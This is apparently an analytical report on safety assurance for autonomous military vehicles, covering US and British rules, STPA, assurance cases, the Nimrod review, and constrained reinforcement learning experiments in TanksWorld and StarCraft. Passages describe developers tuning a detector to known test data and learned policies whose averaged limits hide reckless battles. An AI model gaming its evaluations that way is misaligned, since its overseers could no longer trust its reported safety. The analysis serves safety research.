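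The 2023 version expanded the 2012 one from 15 pages to 24 and added a flowchart and a working group to guide programmes through the process. Breaking Defense found that the update imposed no major new limits. The department's own news service reported that commanders kept their existing duty to follow the law of war and weapon safety rules (Garamone, 2023, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*).

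The directive does not define "appropriate", so one rule can cover both a missile interceptor with seconds to act and an escort watching a road, but compliance is hard to judge. Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) covers a congressional hearing at which Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, testified that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control". A person who supervises several systems may lack the time or information to reject a wrong recommendation. The Patriot crews of 2003 were in a similar position. At the same hearing, Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, urged policymakers to consider not only the degree of autonomy but also whether a system relies on statistical inference, what happens when it fails in a particular setting, and whether anyone can audit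 its decisions later. A tester could check these three things more easily than whether human judgment was "appropriate".

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* ordered the secretary to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, dates the order to 5 June 2026 and notes that the directive previously had no fixed revision cycle. The order put the policy at the centre of an argument in Washington over military AI, which NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* describes. The deadline fell in early September, but Military Times was still citing the 2023 version on 16 September. Congress may also act. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported in July that a Senate panel had approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons.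 In late November, according to Defense Daily's *Defense Watch*, House and Senate leaders were still negotiating the annual defence bill, which often includes such rules.

### Operational testing and the office behind it

Before an army fields the vehicle, operational testers judge whether real users can do their job with it in realistic conditions. *DoD Manual 5000.101*, in force since 9 December 2024, adapts this testing to AI and autonomy and applies to unarmed vehicles as well as armed ones.

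Its most useful rule is probably that testers must keep an independent set of test data that the developers never see. If developers know the test pictures, they can tune the person-detector until it passes, and its score will be a poor guide to how well it works in new places. For the supply vehicle, the reserved set might contain photographs of soldiers lying in heather on a range the developers have never visited. The set has to include some conditions that differ from the training data and some false or misleading inputs.

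Testers must then try the model inside the complete vehicle with its users. They check whether soldiers can predict what it will do and notice when it behaves oddly. The test plan must include a strategy for evaluating safety and a plan for monitoring the vehicle after fielding, so that a change in its software or surroundings can trigger new tests. Testers must also support ways to shut off a misbehaving system or return it to an earlier version.

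The manual sets no pass mark, and it does not apply to reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error. If engineers trained the supply vehicle's planner that way, the testers would have no procedure for it. The manual is to be updated when methods mature, but it has no change notice so far.

Compliance is also uneven. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) covers a survey by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress. The auditors questioned officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 military AI projects. Officials from three projects did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment, and officials from four reported that their system's requirements did not match the department's responsible-AI principles. The sample was small,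 and some of the projects were at an early stage. But the division that teaches these principles had filled only three of its ten posts by February.

The manual came from the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. Congress created the director's post in 1983 because it distrusted the services' tests of their own weapons. The services run most operational tests, and the director approves the plans for major programmes and reports the results to the secretary and to Congress. In May 2025 Hegseth cut the office from 94 staff to 46 and ended its contractor support. He expected the cuts to save more than $300 million a year.

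Hegseth argued that the office duplicated work, went beyond what the law required and slowed the delivery of weapons. The services still have their own test agencies, and troops can die when delays leave them without equipment. Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, called the cut reckless and warned that the remaining staff might not be able to oversee critical programmes. His worry seems well founded for autonomous vehicles. A service's test agency answers to the same leaders who want the vehicle, so it can take over the office's work more easily than it can match the office's independence. Someone also has to write the missing procedures for reinforcement learning. The effect on safety may take years to appear, because faults that testers miss show up only in use.

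Hegseth has since applied the argument about delay directly to safety reviews, though only for counter-drone weapons. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes a memo of 28 September 2026 that directs commanders to weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon. The memo also bars a service from repeating a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. That exception could matter more than the rule for a learning system, since retraining its detector or moving it to a different forest may count as a material change.

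### How Britain divides the question

The British Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936, covers AI in both armed and unarmed systems, so it applies to the supply vehicle's person-detector. It requires teams to assess ethical risk throughout a system's life and to get senior approval when that risk is high. Each major part of the ministry appoints a senior officer for responsible AI. JSP 936 applies alongside the ministry's existing safety rules, and engineers must still show separately that the vehicle is safe.

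Defence Standard 00-056, *Safety Management Requirements for Defence Systems*, requires a contractor to produce a safety case, an assurance case which argues that the system is safe for a given use in a given environment. The American standard also calls for extensive documentation, including hazard logs and assessment reports, but it does not require anyone to set out the reasoning from evidence to conclusion in this way.

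British practice also has a different test for when to stop making a system safer. Those responsible must reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", meaning that any further measure would cost grossly more than it is worth. Suppose a thermal camera would lower the chance of a fatal accident from 0.05 to 0.01 per cent over the supply vehicle's life. At £2 million per life saved, the camera is worth about £800. If it costs £1,500, the army should probably fit it. If it costs £20,000, the army has a good case for leaving it off. The American standard similarly aims to reduce risk as far as cost and schedule allow, but its matrix rates the risk as Serious with or without the camera, so the matrix gives no such reason to buy it.

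The British approach depends more on the quality of the argument. The American matrix at least makes clear who has to sign for a risk, but its rating is only as reliable as the probability someone entered.

### From a loss to an unsafe command

To argue that the vehicle is safe, engineers first need to know how it could hurt someone. Many traditional methods start with a broken part and trace the consequences. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Nancy Leveson of MIT developed, starts with how the system is controlled, because an accident can happen even when every part works if a controller gives the wrong command for the situation.

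Leveson and John Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018) sets out the analysis in four steps. Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They then draw the controllers, the commands each one gives and the feedback it gets. Next, they ask when each command would be unsafe. Finally, they look for reasons a controller might give it at those times.

For the supply vehicle, the losses could include a soldier's death and an undelivered load, since STPA allows a failed mission to count as a loss. The planner is one controller, and "drive forward" is one of its commands. Analysts using STPA check four ways a command can be unsafe.

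| The command "drive forward" | When it is unsafe |
|---|---|
| The planner does not give it | The squad has moved on and the vehicle stands in view of the enemy |
| The planner gives it | A soldier is lying in front of the vehicle |
| The planner gives it too early | A soldier is still unloading water |
| The planner keeps giving it too long | The last soldier has stopped |

In one possible case, the planner commands the vehicle to drive while a soldier is lying in front of it. The squad comes under fire, everyone drops, and the vehicle correctly stops. The person-detector was trained mostly on pictures of standing people, and it loses the nearest soldier in the grass. The mapping software then removes him from the map because it deletes any person it has not seen for two seconds. That rule is sensible on a busy track, where it keeps the map from filling with people who have walked away.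 The map now shows a clear path to another soldier, who is getting up 40 metres ahead, so the planner commands the vehicle to follow him.

In this scenario, the planner's model of its surroundings is wrong even though no component has failed. The analysis leads to a new requirement that when the vehicle's sensors lose track of a person close ahead, the planner must treat that ground as occupied until the sensors confirm it is empty.

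The new requirement makes another entry in the table more likely. In thick grass the sensors may never get a clear view of the ground, so the vehicle could stay in the open after the squad has left. Designers might allow it to back away along its own tracks or to prompt an operator to check the camera image. STPA is good at finding such conflicts before anyone has built the vehicle. However, it provides no probabilities, so analysts cannot use it to place the hazard in the American matrix, and they can still fail to imagine a scenario.

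### A short assurance case

In an assurance case for the supply vehicle, engineers might claim that, in its approved operating conditions, the vehicle has at most a 0.1 per cent chance over its life of killing a soldier lying in its path. That is the upper limit of the Remote probability category. The engineers would split this claim into three subclaims and attach evidence to each.

- The sensors and mapping software miss or lose no more than one lying soldier in 2,000. The evidence is several thousand staged encounters on ground that the developers had not seen.
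- The planner never drives onto ground where it has lost sight of a person until the sensors have seen that ground empty. The evidence is a mathematical check of the planner's rules.
- If the vehicle does touch someone, the low speed and the bumper prevent a death 99 times in 100. The evidence is a series of impact tests with an instrumented dummy.

With 100 encounters in the vehicle's life, these figures give the 0.05 per cent calculated earlier, and the claim seems to hold.

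A defeater is a reason why the argument might fail. There might be a problem with the evidence, for example that a dummy is stiffer than a person. Or the evidence might all be sound, but the reasoning that joins it might be wrong. For example, the engineers multiplied the two failure rates as if the failures were independent. A mechanic who has worked on muddy ranges could object that mud can cause both at once, by getting on the camera so that the vehicle misses people and by packing in behind the bumper so that the switch doesn't close.

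If mud has jammed the bumper in one in ten of the cases where the software misses a soldier, the safeguards fail in about 11 per cent of those cases instead of 1 per cent. The chance of a death over the vehicle's life rises to about 0.5 per cent. The probability class becomes Occasional and the risk returns to High, so a programme executive officer can no longer accept it. The engineers can seal the switch, add a sensor that detects a blocked bumper, or remove muddy ground from the approved conditions, which would restrict where a squad could use the vehicle in November.

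### York's method and the Pentagon's framework

The University of York's SACE method (Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments) helps engineers decide what to include in the safety case for a whole vehicle. Richard Hawkins and colleagues published it in 2022. It has eight stages, each with reusable patterns of argument. Engineers define the operating context, identify hazardous scenarios, and decide on a way of operating that would be safe. They turn this into safety requirements, carry the requirements into the design, and deal with failures that could defeat them. They then show what happens when the vehicle leaves its operating context, and verify the result. A companion method from York, AMLAS, covers components built with machine learning.

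The hard part of assuring a combat vehicle is dealing with what happens when it leaves its operating context, for example when snow begins to fall on the supply vehicle or it enters a village that was not on its route. SACE requires engineers to show that the vehicle will recognise this and move to an acceptable state, so they have to be open about the limits of their safety argument. Since stopping may be the wrong choice under fire, they also have to argue that the software can pick the right fallback state, which is much harder to support with evidence.

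*A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), from the Pentagon's AI office, combines mission and safety in one claim. It proposes that every assurance case should argue that the system, used within its defined scope, will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risks throughout its life. A supply vehicle that never left the depot would hurt nobody, but it would not meet this claim because it would deliver no supplies.

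They also broaden MIL-STD-882E's definitions of hazard and mishap, replacing its list of deaths, injuries and damage with a general term, "harm", which includes damage to "mission outcomes". Failing to deliver plasma to a wounded soldier would therefore count as harm. This makes a failed mission a safety matter on paper, but it also makes it easier to offset a civilian's death against a delivered load, unless the safety case reports the two separately.

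In the first of three phases, developers write down the system's scope, the claims and the evidence each claim will need. They then test, fix and retest until the responsible people accept the case. After fielding, they monitor the system and reassess it at intervals, after major changes and when new risks appear. Kapusta and colleagues want one argument to replace separate reviews because a danger can lie outside every specialist's review. A security team may test the vehicle's network while a safety board checks its mechanics, without either checking whether a printed pattern on a wall could fool the camera and cause an unsafe manoeuvre.

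The framework sets no acceptable level of risk and assigns no roles. Developers, with guidance from their organisation, set the criteria that others will use to express their confidence. This makes the process flexible enough for both an office program and a robot tank, but a developer under pressure to deliver could write criteria that the vehicle already meets. The framework would work better if the official who accepts the risk, or the future users, set the criteria before testing began. Kapusta and colleagues acknowledge that programmes will need more detail before they can apply the framework.

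### Approval task by task

Both methods limit a claim to a stated scope, which an army can make quite small. It could approve the supply vehicle only to follow a squad on woodland tracks in daylight, use it for that, and add fields or darkness once the evidence supports them. The US Army already trains soldiers in a similar way. Its manuals list tasks, the conditions in which a soldier must perform them, and the standard for a pass, so the Army does not assume that a soldier who can drive a truck can also drive it at night without lights.

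Task-by-task approval gets a useful vehicle to troops earlier, exposes fewer people to untested behaviour, and gives the official who accepts the risk a narrower question to decide. But switching between approved tasks may still be dangerous. For example, a vehicle that has passed "follow the squad" and "return to base alone" might switch from the first to the second by turning around while the last soldier is behind it. Testers therefore need to examine each transition as a separate task, and six tasks can have up to 30 transitions.

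A soldier also tends to keep his existing skills when he learns a new one, whereas retraining a neural network to recognise people at night may make it worse at recognising them in daylight. Each update to a shared component puts every approval that relies on it in doubt. The vehicle also has to be kept to its approved tasks, either by a commander who knows them or by runtime assurance software that enforces them. A commander whose squad is out of water at dusk will be tempted to send a vehicle approved only for daylight.

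### Do assurance cases invite confirmation bias?

In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), Leveson objects to safety cases on the grounds that people whose job is to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is and explain away evidence that it isn't. She recommends that engineers try to show that the system is unsafe, as they do in STPA.

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. BAE Systems had recently drawn up a safety case for the Nimrod with the British Ministry of Defence's project team. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the official review led by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, concluded that the safety case was full of errors and that a competent one would have uncovered the danger of fuel leaking near a hot air duct. The people involved had assumed from the start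 that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. BAE Systems left many hazards open or unclassified, and QinetiQ, the project's independent adviser, approved the work without examining it properly.

Defenders of assurance cases reply that defeaters, which are specific reasons for doubt, counter this bias. John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein, at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, proposed in *Eliminative Argumentation* (2015) that confidence should grow only as engineers eliminate defeaters. Under this approach, the number of successful runs by the supply vehicle matters less than whether any of them addressed the objection about mud. The case also records the remaining doubts so that the official who signs can see them.

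The reply is right about the method but probably too optimistic about the people who use it. An engineer who believes in the vehicle can list five weak defeaters, answer them all and feel more certain than before. The Nimrod team could have written "leaking fuel may reach the hot duct" and then quickly dismissed it because this had never happened. Few controlled studies compare cases with and without defeaters, so the benefit is plausible but not well established. Independent review did not save the Nimrod either, because the nominally independent reviewer did little reviewing.

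Leveson's criticism also applies to the alternatives. An engineer who expects the supply vehicle to be safe can choose "Remote" in the matrix with even less explanation, leaving readers no chain of reasoning to challenge. Haddon-Cave could use the written Nimrod case to find where the work had gone wrong, though only after the crew had died. He recommended keeping such cases but making them shorter and calling them "risk cases", so that their authors would stop assuming that the system was safe.

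Each scenario from STPA, such as the software deleting a soldier from its map, can go into the assurance case as a defeater that the engineers have to answer with evidence. People outside the programme, including mechanics and soldiers who have used similar machines in bad weather, should add more defeaters. Someone whose career does not depend on the delivery date should decide when a defeater is closed. In the United States that person might come from the operational test office, although it now has half the staff it once had.

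## How does a learning system trade mission success against safety?

In reinforcement learning, engineers define a score, and software uses trial and error, nearly always in simulation, to find behaviour that earns a high score. The engineers do not write a rule for when a vehicle may risk hitting someone, so the trade between mission and safety depends on a few numbers in the score, or on limits that engineers place around it. The Pentagon's test manual for AI does not cover systems built this way, so testers could miss a badly chosen number.

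The software repeats a cycle in which it receives an observation, takes an action and gets back a number called the reward. The rule that turns observations into actions is the policy, usually a neural network. Training aims to raise the policy's expected total reward over a run,

J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

where π is the policy, r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at each step, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count a little less. At first the policy acts almost at random. After each batch of runs, the training software adjusts the network so that actions followed by more reward than expected become more likely. If engineers trained the supply vehicle's planner this way, they might award a point for each load delivered and deduct points for touching a person. They would never specify how fast to drive past a squad. The planner would settle on whatever speed scored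 well in the simulator.

### A tank battle for safety research

Early test environments for safe learning were small. In DeepMind's AI Safety Gridworlds (2017), one agent moves around a grid, and OpenAI's Safety Gym (2019) has a single simulated robot. *TanksWorld* (Rivera, Lyons and colleagues, 2020), from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, is closer to a military problem, with teams that fight each other while bystanders are in the way.

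Two teams of five tanks fight in a closed arena, where the positions of trees, rocks and buildings change from battle to battle. Neutral tanks move through the arena at random. A policy controls each tank with three numbers between −1 and 1, for speed, turning and firing. The tank fires when the third number is above zero, up to a maximum rate.

The policy receives a map rather than a camera image. The map has 128 × 128 cells in four layers, which show allies, visible enemies, neutral tanks and obstacles. The software centres it on each tank and turns it to match the tank's heading. Because neutral tanks have their own layer, the policy cannot mistake one for an enemy, as the Patriot's software did with the Tornado. When a policy destroys a neutral tank, either the shot went astray or the score made the shot worthwhile.

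Tanks share sightings by a simulated radio with limited range. If Blue 1 is within range of Blue 2, and Blue 2 is within range of an enemy, the enemy appears on Blue 1's map. Sightings can also pass along a longer chain of tanks. A team therefore does best when its tanks stay close enough to keep the chain intact but far enough apart to cover the arena. Researchers can shorten the range after training to test how well a policy performs with an unreliable radio.

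Developers can also replace some teammates with imitations of people, made by recording a person playing and training a network to copy the person's actions. This method is called behaviour cloning. Policies trained only alongside copies of themselves may do badly with human partners. For example, a policy might fire along a line that its copies never cross but a human driver does.

After each battle, TanksWorld returns separate counts of enemy, allied and neutral kills for each tank, and researchers decide how to combine them. Rivera and colleagues give an example that awards a tank 1 point for each enemy kill and deducts 1 point for each allied kill, each neutral kill and its own death. With two neutral tanks in the arena, they put the range at −7 to 5, where the maximum comes from five enemy kills. They don't show how they calculated the minimum, but it matches the score of a tank that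 destroys its four teammates and both neutral tanks and then dies (−4 − 2 − 1).

Within that range, very different battles can have the same score, so the score alone does not show whether bystanders died. A tank that destroys three enemies, harms nobody else and survives scores 3. So does a tank that destroys all five enemies and both neutral tanks and survives.

### Putting a price on violations

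Suppose engineers have to choose between two invented policies. Policy A makes 4 enemy kills and 1.2 safety violations per battle on average, where a violation means destroying an allied or neutral tank. Policy B makes 3 kills and 0.2 violations. The simplest way to compare them is a weighted sum, with a penalty w for each violation:

score = kills − w × violations

Policy A scores 4 − 1.2w and policy B scores 3 − 0.2w, where w is the penalty. They tie at 2.8 when w is 1. A scores higher when w is below 1, and B scores higher when w is above 1.

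Weighted sums are popular because engineers can use them with any reinforcement learning method by changing only the reward. But the weight w determines how much mission success makes up for harm. Setting it to 1 means that destroying one more enemy makes up for killing one teammate or bystander. An official who accepts risk on behalf of an army would probably want to know about that decision, which may be recorded only as a number in a settings file.

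The penalty w also gives poor control over the violation rate. Raising it from 0.99 to 1.01 cuts violations from 1.2 per battle to 0.2, and no setting gives a rate in between. Adding more policies does not always fix this. A steadier policy C, with 3.2 kills and 0.5 violations per battle, would score 3.2 − 0.5w. At a penalty of 1 that is 2.7, just below the other two. A scores higher than C at lower penalties and B scores higher at higher ones, so C is never chosen, although a commander who could tolerate one violation every two battles might prefer it.

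### Limiting the average

Engineers can instead fix the acceptable number of violations and have the software find the price. They ask for the policy that solves

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

where J_R is the expected mission reward, J_C the expected number of violations per battle and d the limit. Suppose d is 0.5. Policy A breaks the limit, and policy B stays well below it. But the software could also choose between them at random before each battle. If it plays A with probability p, the average number of violations is 1.2p + 0.2(1 − p), which reaches 0.5 when p is 0.3. The mixture makes 3.3 kills per battle, slightly more than the steady policy C, so it is the best solution to the problem as written.

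In 30 per cent of battles, the team fights with a policy that commits six times as many violations as the other, which may not be what the engineers intended. The average violation rate hides these reckless battles, and soldiers near the tanks during them get no benefit from the team's caution in other battles.

The usual way to solve the problem is to turn the limit back into a price that the software adjusts during training. This gives a function called the Lagrangian,

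L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d)

where λ is the price of a violation and cannot be negative. Zheng, Singh and Mangharam (2026), in *SafeDiSTL*, set out the standard procedure. The software improves the policy a little at the current price, then updates the price:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(J_C(π) − d))

Here η is a small step size. The penalty for violations rises when the policy exceeds the limit and falls when the policy stays below the limit.

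With only policies A and B available, the penalty weight never settles. When it is below 1, training favours A, which exceeds the limit by 0.7, so the weight rises by 0.7η at each update. When it is above 1, training favours B, which is 0.3 under the limit, so the weight falls by 0.3η. The rises and falls balance when A is in use 30 per cent of the time, which is the same mixture as before. But an engineer who stops training and installs the latest policy will get either A or B. A real network can usually learn policies between A and B, but the same swings can occur, so testers have to measure the violations of the exact policy that goes into the vehicle.

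Shmueli and Shperberg (2026), in *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination*, prove what this kind of updating can guarantee. In a simplified form, each update raises the price by at least η times the excess over the limit. Adding up K updates shows that

average excess ≤ (λ_K − λ_0) / (ηK)

where λ_0 is the starting price and λ_K the price after K updates. If the price grows more slowly than K, the average excess shrinks towards zero. The result covers the average over the whole of training. It puts no bound on how many battles exceed the limit, and it is no help if the price keeps climbing, which can happen when the software has no way to tell a safer action from a dangerous one.

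### Limiting the worst battles

To deal with battles in which a vehicle acts recklessly, engineers need to know how violations are distributed across battles as well as their average. Suppose policy A commits 3 violations in 40 per cent of its battles and none in the rest. Policy B commits 1 violation in 20 per cent of its battles, and policy C commits 1 in half of its battles. These figures give the averages of 1.2, 0.2 and 0.5 violations per battle.

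Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average over the worst cases, for example the worst tenth of battles. The mixture of A and B has 3 violations in 12 per cent of battles, so its worst tenth averages 3. For both B and C, the worst tenth averages 1. If engineers limit this average to 1 violation, they rule out the mixture. The best remaining choice is C, the steady policy that no penalty could select, with 3.2 kills.

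During training, software can calculate CVaR with the formula

CVaR_α = min over t of { t + E[max(C − t, 0)] / α }

where C is the number of violations in a battle, α the fraction of worst cases (0.1 here) and t a threshold that the software varies until the result is as low as possible. For the mixture, the minimum is at t = 3, where it gives 3 again.

The main drawback is that estimating worst cases takes many more runs, because they are rare. In 1,000 simulated battles, the worst tenth is 100 battles, but the worst thousandth is only one. The supply vehicle's most serious accidents are rarer still. If it hits a soldier once in 2,000 encounters, about nine out of ten training batches of 200 encounters will contain no such accident, and the software will learn nothing about these accidents from those batches. Engineers can stage dangerous encounters more often in the simulator, but they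 must then correct for this when they estimate how often accidents would happen in use.

Researchers also use "worst case" in other senses. Shmueli and Shperberg cite one method for teams that limits peak cost as well as average cost, and another that improves the average of each agent's worst returns. A return can be low because the team lost or because it killed bystanders, so the second method protects bystanders only to the extent that the score penalizes killing them.

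Zheng and colleagues penalize the worst moment within a run. Their software records the deepest violation so far, such as how far a package has overlapped an obstacle, and adds a penalty only when a new violation is deeper, so that the penalties over a run add up to the deepest violation. This makes sense for a scraped package, but if engineers used it for people, a second death no worse than the first would add no penalty. The method also averages over runs, so many good runs can still offset a few terrible ones.

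*Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaces the limit on violations over a whole run with a survival constraint at each step. On eight simulated robot tasks from the widely used Safety-Gymnasium benchmark, its two methods substantially reduced violations compared with a learner that ignored them. However, the benchmark limits violations over a whole run, and a policy that does well under one of these rules may not satisfy the other.

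### Putting safety first

Some people would object to any trade between kills and lives. A strict priority rule avoids such trades by choosing the policy with the fewest violations and using mission success only to break ties. This rule selects B from the three invented policies.

Strict priority for safety would also rank a tank that never moves or fires above policy B, because that tank commits no violations. Any useful vehicle carries some risk, so strict priority nearly always ranks doing nothing first. The rule is also sensitive to noise. If two policies have 0.200 and 0.201 violations per battle in simulation, the rule selects the first even if the second wins twice as often, and the difference in violations may be due to chance.

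A more practical version treats every policy whose unsafe behavior stays below a limit as safe enough, and looks for the most effective one. This is the constrained problem again, but the software can solve it without a penalty weight. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) includes one such method, CRPO, in a comparison of safe learning methods. When the estimated level of unsafe behavior is over the limit, CRPO changes the policy only to reduce that level. Otherwise it changes the policy only to gain reward.

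TanksWorld's separate counts would let engineers apply priorities to different groups of people. They could set a very low limit for neutral kills, a second limit for allied kills, and maximise enemy kills within both. Each limit gets its own price:

L = J_R − λ_N(J_N − d_N) − λ_A(J_A − d_A)

where N stands for neutral and A for allied. A team could then no longer make up for a dead bystander by saving a teammate, or by destroying another enemy. But each limit still applies only to an average, and none of these methods can guarantee that a given battle will be free of violations. For that, engineers need a separate onboard monitor that can override the policy.

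### Raising the penalty gradually

The main published learning experiment in TanksWorld tested when to introduce the penalty. Staley, Rivera and Llorens (2021), in *The AI Arena*, trained five tanks that shared one policy, using proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common method that keeps each change to the policy small. The team fought four types of opponent in parallel: one that stood still, one that acted at random, and an aggressive team and a passive team that the researchers had trained beforehand and then frozen.

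The researchers trained one team of tanks with a constant penalty of 0.3 for safety violations. For a second team, they raised the penalty from 0 to 0.3 in steps of 0.05, so that the tanks could first learn to fight. The team with the constant penalty levelled off at a score just below 0, and the team with the rising penalty ended higher.

Rivera, Staley and Llorens (2022) republished the experiment in a journal article, *Learning multi-agent cooperation*. They define the penalty as one for damaging or killing an allied or neutral tank, and they attribute the weaker result to early penalties that inhibited exploration. This explanation is plausible because tanks fire more or less at random at the start of training, and some shots hit teammates. A policy that loses points this way may stop firing before it has hit enough enemies to learn that firing can earn points.

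This explanation also makes the result harder to interpret. The score adds rewards for enemy kills and damage to penalties for harming allied and neutral tanks, so a team that never fires gets about 0. The team with the constant penalty may therefore have been ineffective but very safe. Suppose an enemy kill is worth 1 point and the team with the gradual penalty made two enemy kills and two violations per battle. With a penalty of 0.3 per violation, it would score 2 − 2 × 0.3 = 1.4, clearly better than a team that never fires, despite committing two more violations per battle. Both publications report only the combined score, so the experiment is fair evidence that a gradual penalty helps a team earn more points, but not that it makes the team safer. The learning curves are comparable only at the end of training, when both teams faced the same penalty.

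The two descriptions of the schedule do not match either. According to the text, the researchers spread the increases evenly over four million steps, which would be about 570,000 steps for each of the seven penalty levels. The caption under the learning curves describes three rounds of training with the same seven levels. The journal version includes both descriptions, so anyone repeating the experiment would have to guess or look in the code.

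The 2022 article appears to contain the latest published TanksWorld results. Rivera and colleagues had announced plans in 2020 to establish baselines and then hold a competition. The 2022 experiment did not test imitated human teammates or a shorter radio range, so two of the TanksWorld features most relevant to combat vehicles remain largely unused.

### Casualties and prices in StarCraft

Among recent work, Shmueli and Shperberg's experiments in the video game StarCraft come closest to a tank battle. Their learning software builds a simulator, called a world model, from earlier battles. It then trains mostly on battles that the world model generates, but uses battles in the actual game to set the penalty for casualties.

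They compared the new method with two established methods for teams in 24 combinations of battle and casualty limit. MAPPO-Lagrangian is a team version of PPO with an adjustable penalty for casualties, and MACPO restricts each change to the policy so that estimated casualties stay within the limit. After 100,000 steps of play, the new method had fewer casualties than both rivals in 23 combinations and won more often in 22. With 50 times as much play, MAPPO-Lagrangian was ahead on both measures in 18. The new method therefore mainly reduces the play needed for training, which would help an army whose realistic simulator is slow, but it does not make the final policy safer.

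The researchers also varied the weight on the safety penalty in a battle of eight marines against eight, with a limit of zero casualties. The penalty is the number of marines lost. In most cases, it also includes the survivors if any enemy is still alive at the end, so that the marines can't avoid it by hiding. The maximum penalty is 8. Each row averages three training runs.

| Price of casualties | Average cost | Battles won |
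|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.28 | 63% |
| Adjusted during training, reaching 0.54 | 2.05 | 95% |
| Fixed at 1 | 1.75 | 97% |
| Fixed at 5 | 8.00 | 0% |

With a moderate penalty, the marines cut their losses by about two thirds and also won more battles. With a penalty of 5, they avoided combat until time ran out and received the full penalty in every battle. A high penalty from the start had made the team useless without making it safe by its own measure. This supports the explanation for the AI Arena result, and here the separate figures show what happened.

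No method of setting the penalty weight met the limit of zero, and the adjustable weight rose too slowly to reach the best value in the time available. A weight of 1 in this experiment doesn't mean that one kill offsets one casualty, because the software first rescales rewards and penalties by how much they vary. The same weight can therefore mean very different numbers of kills per casualty in two training programmes.

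The table may give too favourable a picture for a combat vehicle. Marines who stay alive can keep shooting, so protecting them helps to win the battle. Protecting a bystander doesn't help to win and may mean holding fire. The conflict is clearer in the researchers' experiments with simulated robots, which earn reward but have to keep to a speed limit. Without a penalty for speeding, a two-legged robot broke the limit in more than 400 of the 1,000 steps in a run. With a fixed penalty of 1, it stayed within the 5 speeding steps allowed. With the adjustable penalty, it exceeded that allowance by a factor of 3.6 while earning about the same reward.

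Policies also exceeded their limits during training. A four-legged robot with a budget of 25 steps over the speed limit averaged 83 at one point before returning to 17. This does no harm in a simulator, but it is a good reason not to let a policy keep learning in a vehicle that drives among soldiers.

In 17 of the 18 runs that Shmueli and Shperberg checked, the world model predicted less safety cost than actually occurred. In two of the settings, the marine battle and one robot task, the shortfall was about a third. Software that set its safety penalty from these predictions would appear to meet a limit that it was breaking. Shmueli and Shperberg therefore set the penalty from measured costs. Those measurements come from a game or a simulator, however, and may not carry over to the field.

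### Finding out which vehicle was responsible

When a team breaks a safety limit, the software also has to work out which vehicles' actions to change. TanksWorld records which tank destroyed a neutral one, but a teammate may have caused the accident by blocking the clear line of fire. If the software penalises every tank equally, those that did not contribute to the accident learn to hold back.

Zheng and colleagues tested a remedy on three simulated robots that push a package around obstacles. Their software calculates how strongly each robot's action affected the safety margin over the whole run, by differentiating through the equations of the simulator. If zᵢ is the size of that effect for robot i, the robot receives the share

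wᵢ = zᵢ / (z₁ + z₂ + z₃)

of the cost at that moment. The total cost stays the same. The table gives the results with one obstacle, averaged over six training runs with 500 test runs each. MAPPO is PPO for teams, with no safety term.

| Method | Reached the goal | Never touched the obstacle | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAPPO | 75.7% | 10.4% | 8.8% |
| MACPO | 0.0% | 9.1% | 0.0% |
| MAPPO-Lagrangian | 33.9% | 33.4% | 7.0% |
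| SafeDiSTL | 42.2% | 82.0% | 35.6% |

MAPPO-Lagrangian reached the goal in a third of runs and avoided the obstacle in a third, but it did both in only 7 per cent (last column), fewer than MAPPO, which ignored safety. Many of its safe runs were safe because the package never reached the goal. MACPO never delivered the package and hit the obstacle in about nine runs out of ten. For the supply vehicle, testers should likewise count the missions in which it delivered its load and endangered nobody, alongside the two separate rates.

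SafeDiSTL was clearly best with one obstacle, but with three obstacles its combined success rate fell to 3.5 per cent, against 2.2 per cent for MAPPO-Lagrangian, a gap about as large as the variation between training runs. The method also needs a simulator whose equations it can differentiate, which is difficult when objects collide. It measures how much a robot influenced a violation but not whether that influence helped or harmed, so a robot that swerved to prevent a collision could get much of the blame. Zheng and colleagues have not yet tried the method on real robots.

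In a second test, four simulated vehicles had to pass through two narrow gaps without breaking their communication chain, much as TanksWorld teams have to stay within radio range. SafeDiSTL reached the destination with the chain intact in 44 per cent of runs. That is a strong result for the benchmark, but a vehicle that has to keep its radio link would need a much higher success rate.

### What the benchmarks measure

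Tomilin and colleagues compared seven safe learning methods on eight tasks, each with a single simulated robot and three levels of difficulty, and found that no method was best in every case. They call a policy safe if its average cost per run is below 25, where a unit of cost might be a step above a speed limit or a collision with an obstacle, depending on the task. This threshold is useful for comparing algorithms, but it does not represent the risk an army would accept, and a policy that meets it may break the rules several times in every run.

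According to the same comparison, learning safe behaviour directly from images remains largely unsolved. TanksWorld avoids the problem by giving its policies a labelled map. A combat vehicle would have to build that map from its own cameras and laser scanner, and the map would include its person-detector's errors. The same policy would therefore probably commit more violations with realistic sensors than it does in TanksWorld.

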